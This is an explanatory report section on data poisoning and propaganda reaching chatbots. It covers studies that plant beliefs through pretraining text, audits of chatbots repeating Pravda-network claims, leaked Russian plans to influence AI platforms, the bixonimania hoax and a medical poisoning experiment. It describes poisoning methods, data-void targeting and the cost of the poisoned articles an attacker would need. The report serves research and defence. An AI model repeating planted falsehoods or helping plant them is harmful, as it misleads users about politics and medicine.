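This is still a correlation. Countries that control their media differ from free ones in other ways, including how much independent writing exists in their language. Good Authority reports that a later run on 38 countries with GPT-5.5 found the same relationship, so the pattern is not limited to the older models in the original study.

A government can also influence a model by regulating the company that makes it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes such mandated restrictions from biases that a model inherits from its training data. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts.

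### Whether this counts as poisoning

Chinese newspapers printed their scripted articles to influence human readers, and many of the articles appeared before chatbots were in wide use. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government was trying to influence chatbots through this text. Data poisoning is deliberate, and they describe the mechanism here as similar but not necessarily dependent on intent.

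They do argue that governments now have a reason to try. State outlets rarely charge readers and do not depend on advertising or subscriptions as independent papers do, so their text stays free for crawlers to collect. Many independent publishers put their articles behind paywalls, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to keep their work out of training data. A government that already controls its press could therefore influence foreign chatbots at little extra cost, and users would not see where the message came from. This is a plausible forecast about motives, so it counts as a hypothesis (grade D) in Matsuoka's grading.

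There are good reasons not to call everything that slants a model "poisoning". If the term covered every institution that publishes a lot of consistent text, it would no longer distinguish attacks. Waight and colleagues also examined 41 national vaccine schedules and found signs that public health agencies shape answers in much the same way, but few people would call that poisoning. *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington*, a blog post responding to the study, argues that the study's criteria would apply equally to patriotic stories about American history in English-language sources.

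A developer who suspects poisoning looks for planted pages and whoever planted them. In this case there may be no planted pages, and the remedy is to balance the data, for example by adding independent writing in the affected language. But if a ministry did start publishing for crawlers, its articles might look just like those it already publishes for citizens. Proof of poisoning would then have to come from outside the text, such as from a leaked instruction or a contract. The next section covers the Russian sites that researchers suspect of writing for chatbots.

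### Planting a chosen belief

An advertiser or a saboteur may want a model to make one particular claim, rather than shift its opinions across a whole subject as state media does. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned pretraining text could do this and whether the effect would survive post-training. They trained models in five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

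The belief-manipulation part of the study had 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson, and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. For each product pair the researchers chose a winner at random, and for each factual pair they chose the wrong answer. The poison consisted of invented conversations in which an assistant always gave the chosen answer. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, used 40 in training, and kept 10 for the test. An attack succeeded on a test question $x$ if the model found the planted answer more probable than its rival:

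$$
p(y_{\text{planted}} \mid x) > p(y_{\text{rival}} \mid x)
$$

After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts, without any trigger. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with invented areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas covers about 268,600 square miles.

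The test compares two prepared answers, so an attack can pass it more easily than it could make a model state a falsehood unprompted. The attack also used a lot of poison. At 0.1% of the training data, it came to 100 million tokens, and with only 4,000 short training questions, the models must have seen the same material many times. Software that removes duplicates would probably have deleted much of it. Zhang and colleagues argue that belief manipulation would get past most other filters, because the poison is ordinary English without the gibberish or abuse that filters look for.

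Graf and colleagues found much less persistence. In their test of brand preferences, most of the shift disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. The format of the poison may explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations between a user and an assistant, which closely resembled their later tests of the models. A planted preference can survive post-training, but it does not always do so.

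The effect of false text also depends on how much true text the model is trained on about the same subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four models with up to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 subjects, and varied how much of it was false. When 10% of this text was false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. These shares of false text count only text about the facts being tested, so they are not comparable with a 0.1% poison rate across a whole training set.

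Models often kept giving the right answer for a long stretch of training, then abruptly switched to the false one. Models partway through training could also produce fluent justifications for a false answer, for example that helium has four protons. But Churina and colleagues did not put the models through post-training, and their training text contained only the chosen facts. A model that also learns from millions of unrelated pages might respond differently.

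*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a related result from fine-tuning a model to express fondness for a chosen person or thing. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered and doubling their number did not help. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, by contrast, the number mattered most. Opinions may behave differently because other pages contradict them. If so, someone planting an opinion has to outweigh those pages, which is easiest for a publisher as large as a state or on a subject that few others write about.

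### Who is misled and why it is hard to correct

People who ask about politics in the language of a country with a controlled press are the most exposed, even if they live abroad. Waight and colleagues expect the strongest influence where an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers outside the country. Turkmen and Tajik fit that description better than Chinese.

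The slant can reach people who never use a chatbot. In a sample of Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half of the users asked the model to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. A teacher or colleague who reads the result will take it for the user's own view. Conversations about Chinese politics made up only an estimated 1.7% of all those in Chinese, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a lot of people.

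Asking a model the same question in another language is a useful but imperfect check, because falsehoods learned in one language partly carry over to others. Churina and colleagues found that their English-trained models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian. The Russian answers were more often unclear, while the English ones more often repeated the planted falsehood. The check also doesn't help people who speak only one language.

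Developers could hide the gap between languages, for example by translating every question into English before answering it, but Waight and colleagues note that this would leave the influence of powerful institutions in place. They also cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training data without making the model worse. Much of the slant also lies in emphasis and omission, so there is often no single false sentence to correct.

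Models may come to believe a false claim even when the training text clearly warns that it is false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described an invented event, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres, and repeatedly stated that it was false. The average rate of belief in such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% in a model with 397 billion parameters. The same models recognised the claims as false when they received the documents in a prompt.

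*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which disclaimers weakened the model's belief in outlandish claims but had little effect on its belief in plausible ones. Both results come from fine-tuning on documents made for the purpose, and ordinary pretraining may work differently. Still, they raise the possibility that fact-checking articles, which have to repeat a false claim to refute it, sometimes help teach it.

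Users also can't rely on arguing with a chatbot to correct false beliefs it learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares false beliefs from a prompt with those from fine-tuning on 10,000 invented documents about a single fact. The fine-tuned beliefs held up better when a user disputed them over several turns.

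## Whether propaganda sites have changed what chatbots say

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in dozens of languages. Many researchers suspect its operators are writing more for chatbots than for people, which would make it a case of LLM grooming. Several groups have tested how often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. Their main figures range from 5% to about 70%, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

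### A network that seems to write for machines

The network launched in April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By March 2025 it had about 150 sites covering 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, which describes research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own. NewsGuard counted at least 207 provably false claims on them. According to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, the French government agency Viginum exposed the operation in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat.

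Axios gives an estimate of 3.6 million articles for 2024. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024, according to Pulse-Z. The 2024 figures differ, since 3.6 million a year is nearly 10,000 a day, but both are far more than any newspaper publishes.

The American Sunlight Project (2025), a group that studies disinformation, examined the network's largely identical, automated pages and concluded that the network appeared to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), notes that the English-language site also gives crawlers a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages that makes the whole site quick to copy. But plenty of ordinary sites have sitemaps too, to help search engines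 find their pages.

The operators may have other motives. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) raises the possibility that republishing state media under unfamiliar names is a way around the sanctions on outlets such as RT and Sputnik. Axios quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that with such material "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan had his own network of fake news sites, so his talk shows that the idea of influencing AI was circulating, but it doesn't show why anyone set up Pravda.

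### From the web archive into a model

Pravda pages have reached the archives that developers use to train models. In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held roughly 40,000, according to DFRLab. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up 0.002% of it.

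DFRLab expects this material to skew future models, and cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues as a reason for concern. That comparison is weak, because the experiment planted a backdoor, while this material promotes a view of a war that thousands of other sources also write about. The risk is greater on topics such as an obscure village or an invented scandal, where copies of a Pravda article might make up most of a model's training data.

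Pravda's claims can also reach models indirectly, through Wikipedia, which many models train on. DFRLab and its partner CheckFirst found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. Developers can at least remove the Pravda sites themselves from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, describes a filter that deletes text from domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network.

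DFRLab tested whether propaganda in Common Crawl's archive ends up in a model's weights. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model without assistant training, the opening sentence of a known article and let the model continue the text. The model had no web search, so anything it reproduced must have come from training. It completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

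But the same test failed for a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived copies are missing that text and models couldn't have learned it from them.

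DFRLab could not run a meaningful test for Pravda itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. Even when a model has memorised an article, such as RT's biolab story, its answers can still describe the story as false.

### Six audits with very different results

Audits test released chatbots by asking them questions and examining the answers. The most widely cited is NewsGuard's audit of March 2025. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, NewsGuard put each false claim to every chatbot as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a "malign" request, such as one for an article promoting the claim. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the breakdown of the answers.

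*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) reused five of NewsGuard's questions a month later and added eight new ones. The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that is under EU and US sanctions and was founded by the late Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported the results in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

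The two newest audits are much larger. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO-accredited Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined which sources AI search assistants cited during Latvia's parliamentary election. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine.

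| Audit | Questions and sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, in three styles, to ten chatbots; 450 answers | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, to four chatbots in two countries; 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from the fake human rights group, to five models in three languages | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated the group's reporting as legitimate |
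| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage, to two models; 128 answers from each | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Election questions in three languages, to four assistants; 18,263 answers | Hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions to five models; nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from propaganda |

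These results can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because each team tested different models with different questions. Some of the models were also out of date. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had tested a since-retired model that was available only to developers and was never the public ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that Demos had tested its raw model, not its finished product.

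### Repeating, citing and endorsing

GDI's 70% counts any answer that contains the contested claim, even one that warns against it. For example, its researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The researchers asked Mistral Large the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from a plain yes, which cited the ministry but gave no warning, to a statement that no evidence supported the claim.

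Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As shares of all 128 answers, that comes to:

$$
0.70 \times 0.28 \approx 20\% \quad \text{(Claude)} \qquad\qquad 0.71 \times 0.48 \approx 34\% \quad \text{(Mistral)}
$$

These figures are still worrying, but they are far below 70%. They are also a better guide to how often a user would be given a false claim as fact.

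NewsGuard's earlier work has the same ambiguity. Its June 2024 audit tested claims from Dougan's sites. According to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 152 of 570 answers contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated a false claim with a disclaimer. The published rate of 31.75% includes both groups, and would fall to 26.7% without the answers that carried a disclaimer.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard's 2025 report conflates claims a chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. The Decoder's breakdown partly addresses the first complaint, because it lists 48.2% of the answers separately as debunkings and 18.2% as inconclusive.

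In the Demos study, another 30.9% of answers were in a middle category because they discussed the topic without telling the user that a source was under sanctions. Adding them to the 16.6% in the table would raise the headline figure to 47.5%, but an answer can omit where a source comes from without endorsing what it claims.

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site without endorsing its claims. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, only four of which used the link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side in a set of "conflicting reports", which can make an invented story look like a real dispute. Only one of the 30 identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

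The Latvian study counts citations too, and describes the answers as generally factual. A chatbot can reasonably cite the Kremlin's website for what the Kremlin said, but it should say whose website it is, which the assistants rarely did. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, finds that major AI platforms cite propaganda "most of the time" when answering questions about international conflicts. It counts propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries", a much wider category than the Pravda network or even Russian state media.

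Counting links can also miss sources that influenced an answer. GDI noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

### Language and product

The largest gap in the Latvian study was between languages. The same assistants cited hostile-state sources almost nine times as often in Russian as in Latvian. The problem also exists outside Latvia, as the Russian-language figure during Sweden's 2026 election was 20.9%. But Latvia's Russian-language media seem to have made it worse there.

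ISD had asked four chatbots about the war in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of the answers. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, describes the effect of language in that study as marginal. The two findings are compatible, because ISD did not test Russian. Searches in Russian bring up far more Russian state media than searches in Italian or German, and an audit limited to western European languages will miss this difference.

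The type of product also matters. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports how chatbots and search engines handled false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. Chatbots debunked most of the claims and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, a difference that a single figure for "AI" would hide. People who never open a chatbot still see these summaries.

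### How the choice of questions changes the headline

An Armenian study is detailed enough to show how much the choice of questions matters. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, tested seven false or misleading narratives from the country's 2026 election. They put each narrative to four free chatbots in three languages, as a neutral question, a leading question and a role-play instruction (for example, to write as a pro-Russian analyst), and ran every prompt twice. That makes 504 answers, or 168 for each prompt style.

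The answers contained direct propaganda in 7.2% of neutral cases, 4.2% of leading cases and 53.3% of role-play cases. If $w$ is the share of each style in the audit, the headline rate is:

$$
R = 7.2\%\, w_{\text{neutral}} + 4.2\%\, w_{\text{leading}} + 53.3\%\, w_{\text{role-play}}
$$

With equal shares, $R$ is 21.6%. An audit with nine neutral questions for every role-play instruction would report 11.8% for the same chatbots.

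The choice of narratives matters just as much. Eleven of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions concerned one claim, that international stars had criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Each narrative accounts for 24 neutral answers, so the same data support all of these headlines:

| Answers counted | Share containing propaganda |
|---|---|
| Neutral questions, without the claim about celebrities | 1 of 144, or 0.7% |
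| All neutral questions | 7.2% |
| All three styles in equal numbers | 21.6% |
| Neutral questions about celebrities only | 11 of 24, or 46% |
| Role-play instructions only | 53.3% |

These rates are all correct, but they measure different risks. A user who asks for a propaganda article and gets one has not been misled, although readers of the article may be. Neutral questions are a closer test of what happens to someone looking for information. The chatbots did slightly better on leading questions than on neutral ones, perhaps because models recognise an openly false premise more easily.

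Even the celebrity claim may have little to do with propaganda sites. It spread through fake videos of the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, but Claude named a different singer, Serj Tankian, and Gemini named two other artists. Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such criticism from any of them. The chatbots may have picked up the story online and added names, or they may have guessed that some famous person had criticised a prime minister.

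NewsGuard's 33.5% likewise averages over three styles of request, including malign ones. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used so few questions. Small samples make results less certain, but they don't bias them in a particular direction. The upward bias more likely came from how researchers chose the questions. Greene and Shapiro's own results fit that explanation, because the rate fell further when the questions came from ordinary news instead of propaganda.

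### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. A data void is a question that reliable sources barely cover, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from the researchers' own questions about details found only in Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about well-known claims that reputable media had widely debunked.

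This is good evidence that flooding the web did not give Pravda influence over well-covered topics. It doesn't rule out grooming, because someone who wants to reach chatbots has good reason to target voids, where there is little reliable coverage, or to create them. Lawfare describes false stories about luxury purchases that contain distinctive names, such as "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus. Hardly any reliable outlet has written about a purchase that never happened, so a search for those names returns the propaganda. NewsGuard found several chatbots repeating such stories and citing Russian propaganda sites.

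Grooming explains why somebody published the pages, and a data void explains why a search engine or model had nothing better to use, so both can apply to the same invented scandal.

Neither explanation fits the Latvian results well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what data voids would produce. Citations of these sources did not increase before the election, though a coordinated campaign might have caused an increase, and the covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of them. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources in Russian, a problem that would exist even if nobody had tried to influence a chatbot.

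None of this establishes data poisoning. A link to a web page is evidence of retrieval, because a model that had learned the falsehood in training would not need to look it up. Timing sometimes shows whether a claim came from search or training. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* had described how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. Developers do not normally train a model on new web pages and release it in under two weeks, so the tools almost certainly found the claims by searching.

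For older claims, the most useful test is to ask again with web search switched off. If the falsehood persists, the model may have learned it, but it may also be guessing or agreeing with the question. An auditor can measure the guessing with a control claim, a similar falsehood that nobody has ever published:

$$
\text{learned effect} = P(\text{repeats planted claim}) - P(\text{repeats control claim})
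$$

Both probabilities are for the model with search off. Suppose a model's answers place a certain village under Russian control 30% of the time, and a comparable village that no propaganda site has mentioned 25% of the time. The planted text could account for only 5 percentage points. The test also requires a model whose training data is recent enough to include the propaganda, which is why DFRLab's experiment could not determine whether Pravda had changed chatbots' answers.

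Even if a model clearly learned a claim in training, it might not have learned it from Pravda. The network copies its articles from other sources, so the model could have learned the same claim from RT, TASS (Russia's state news agency) or a Telegram channel. To separate these sources, a developer would have to train one model with the Pravda pages and another without them, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese scripted news.

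Changing what the search tool can find would test the role of data voids. GDI tried a version of this by blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and in one with it. But the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other), and GDI considers the sample too small to show a difference. Claude may have found the same claims on sites that were not blocked. Publishing a reliable account of the topic would be a more direct test, because answers should improve once the search tool has something better to retrieve.

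### What the leaked documents show about intent

The best evidence that Russian operators want to influence chatbots concerns the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. According to one plan, dated 15 January 2026 and aimed at Germany, workers had created 200,000 web pages. The plan's goals included editing 100 articles a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month.

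Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, found what appears to be the same German project in a list of eight plans for the year. The list describes the project as an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base". The leaked chats also show officials from Russia's presidential administration overseeing the agency's projects and funding.

Another proposal, for Armenia, was to clone Wikipedia and insert Russia-friendly claims into its most-read pages. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that were created in January 2026. The sites' hosting company suspended them on 9 June, two days after the country's election.

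The files are probably genuine. Most have no company logo, but European officials and researchers recognised their content and style from an earlier leak. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in screenshots of the operators' publishing system had existed, and almost all shared one Russian internet address. Laine and colleagues caution that it is often unclear whether a file came from the agency, the presidential administration or somewhere else.

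This is evidence of intent, but only for the people behind these projects. The reporting does not link the German or Armenian plans to the Pravda network. "Train" also may not mean getting pages into a training set, since the same plan targets search engines, and chatbots get much of their information through search.

A target in a planning document also doesn't show what a campaign achieved. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. An agency that reports to the officials who fund it has reason to promise six AI platforms a month whether or not it can reach one.

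### How many readers it reaches

The audits measure what happens when a researcher asks a particular question. The number of people who come away with a false belief depends on more than that:

$$
\text{people misled} = N \times q \times r \times b
$$

Here $N$ is the number of chatbot users, $q$ the share who ask about a topic the propaganda covers, $r$ the share of those who receive the false claim as fact, and $b$ the share of those who then believe it. The audits estimate $r$, usually for questions chosen to make it high. Alyukov and colleagues think $q$ is small for Pravda's claims, because a chatbot is likely to answer wrongly only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered topic.

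Many people ask chatbots about politics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. The figure doesn't measure how many of them asked about anything a propaganda site had covered.

Almost nothing is known about $b$. According to the leaked files, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai got 86 million views. The operators counted these views themselves, mostly on social media, and people who viewed the story didn't necessarily believe it. Pashinyan won the Armenian election decisively despite the campaign against him, but one result isn't enough to tell how many votes he lost because of the false stories.

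Experiments could measure belief directly. In trials with 2,858 people, the UK AI Security Institute recorded participants' beliefs about four political issues, then had them research two of those issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. A similar trial could randomly give some people chatbot answers that contain a planted claim and others answers that debunk it or present it as disputed. A comparison with search engines would also matter, because NPR and NewsGuard found that search engines passed on more propaganda uncritically than chatbots did. A person who switches from search engines to chatbots may therefore see less of it.

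## Falsified documents planted by competitors, hoaxers and other outsiders

A firm that wants to discredit a rival's product often needs to change only one chatbot answer, on a subject that hardly anyone else has covered. A handful of documents can be enough for that, and sometimes one is. Propaganda networks publish millions of pages because they want to change what chatbots say about wars and elections, which many other people also write about.

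### From upload to answer

In an invented example, a hearing-aid maker forges a test report saying that a competitor's hearing aid overheats in the ear. The firm posts the report online in the name of a laboratory that does not exist. Later, a customer asks a chatbot whether the competitor's hearing aid is safe.

The report can reach the customer quickly through retrieval. A search engine may index it within hours. When the customer asks the question, the assistant retrieves the best-matching pages from the search engine. Software copies passages from those pages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them, perhaps with a link. The report affects answers only while it ranks near the top of the results.

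A forged report takes much longer to influence a model through training than through search, because the finished model typically reaches the public months after the upload. A crawler has to copy the report, which must then get past the developer's filters. One copy among billions of pages would usually have little effect on the model, so the forger would have to repeat the claim in many documents. Once released, the model may repeat the claim without searching for anything.

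An investigator can tell the two routes apart with a few checks:

| Check | If retrieval is the cause | If training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with web search switched off | The claim usually disappears | The claim may remain |
| With search on, ask an older model whose training data ends before the upload | The model may still repeat the claim | The model does not repeat it |
| Delete the document and wait for search engines to update | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
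| With search off, ask for a detail found only in the forgery, such as an invented serial number | The model cannot supply it | The model may supply it |

The last check is the hardest to pass by luck, because a model might guess that a hearing aid overheats but is very unlikely to guess a serial number. Failing the check is weaker evidence than passing it, because a model can learn the gist of a document without memorising its details. A model can also use both routes, if it has learned a claim and then finds it again by searching.

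### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up a disease to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. The disease, bixonimania, was supposedly a discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. Even the name was a clue that it was fake, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts in early 2024, followed by two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review.

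The papers were full of jokes. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser". This author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The methods section described the entire paper and its 50 participants as made up. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation among their funders.

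In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that the search engine Perplexity also presented the condition as real. Some of these answers came from direct questions about bixonimania, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

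When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned spending lots of time in front of a screen. Most patients with pink eyelids would therefore have heard several real diagnoses first. Someone who had seen the name online and asked about it directly was more likely to get a confident description of the nonexistent disease.

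Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax around Common Crawl, but chatbots' first answers about the disease are much more likely to have come from web retrieval than from training. The earliest blog post appeared on 16 March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, and chatbots were describing the disease that same April. Six weeks at most is very little time for new pages to reach a released model through training. Copilot and Perplexity also routinely search the web, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. The case is often cited as proof that models absorb whatever is in their training data, but the dates suggest that the first answers don't show this.

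Later answers are harder to interpret. By 2026, newer models could have learned the word in training, but neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports a test with search switched off. In March 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real. Different search results or the ordinary randomness of a model's answers could explain the change. Some chatbots may also have answered as if an unfamiliar word were a real disease, which a control question about an unpublished invented disease could have revealed.

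The hoax also fooled people. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles under their eyes. Their article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024. In discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, which is plausible, but she reports no before-and-after comparison.

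*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The retraction notice mentions three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and states that the editors no longer trusted the accuracy or origin of the work. The three researchers disagreed with the decision. The preprint server has taken down both hoax papers.

Nobody has established whether the researchers found the preprint through a chatbot or cited it without reading it. Invented references are a wider problem in medicine. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work by the same researchers, who flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in PubMed Central, a large archive of medical papers. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Editors can catch such references by checking whether the cited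 work exists, but the bixonimania preprint did exist, so they would have had to read it to discover the joke.

### Medical falsehoods in the training data

A controlled experiment is more useful as evidence about training itself. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, that contradicted accepted medical practice. The team's hospital, NYU Langone, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team then replaced part of The Pile, a well-known open training dataset, with these articles and trained models on the result.

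The researchers trained their own models for the attack, according to the paper's supplement. These were much smaller than GPT-4 and Llama 2, which the hospital's account names as the targets. Seven had 1.3 billion parameters. One of these was trained on clean data, and six on data that was 0.5% or 1% poisoned. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens, using much less poison. They then had the models continue openings such as the name of a treatment followed by the word "risks", and people checked the resulting passages for harmful advice.

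The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that produced a significant effect was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful passages. The rise is modest, but it matters because users could not tell which passages were affected, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, including questions from medical licensing exams.

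The articles were also very cheap. The supplement puts the bill for all 50,000 at less than $100, or at most a fifth of a cent each. The number that would make up 0.001% of the larger model's training data is:

$$
\frac{0.00001 \times 104{,}700{,}000{,}000}{600} \approx 1{,}745
$$

Writing the articles would cost about $3.50. If a training set of 15 trillion tokens required the same percentage, an attacker would need 250,000 articles, costing about $500. The percentage may matter more here than it does for backdoors, because true articles about the same treatment counteract a medical falsehood. A rarely mentioned drug should therefore be easier to attack than depression or stroke, which were among the most common medical terms in The Pile.

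As in the 250-document experiment, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but they also sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily an outsider could have added to them. They classed Common Crawl, GitHub and discussion sites as vulnerable, and PubMed Central as stable because of peer review. Most of the medical terms came from PubMed's papers and abstracts, which should limit what an outsider can do. But PubMed Central also includes *Cureus* articles, so bixonimania got into a source the researchers had classed as stable.

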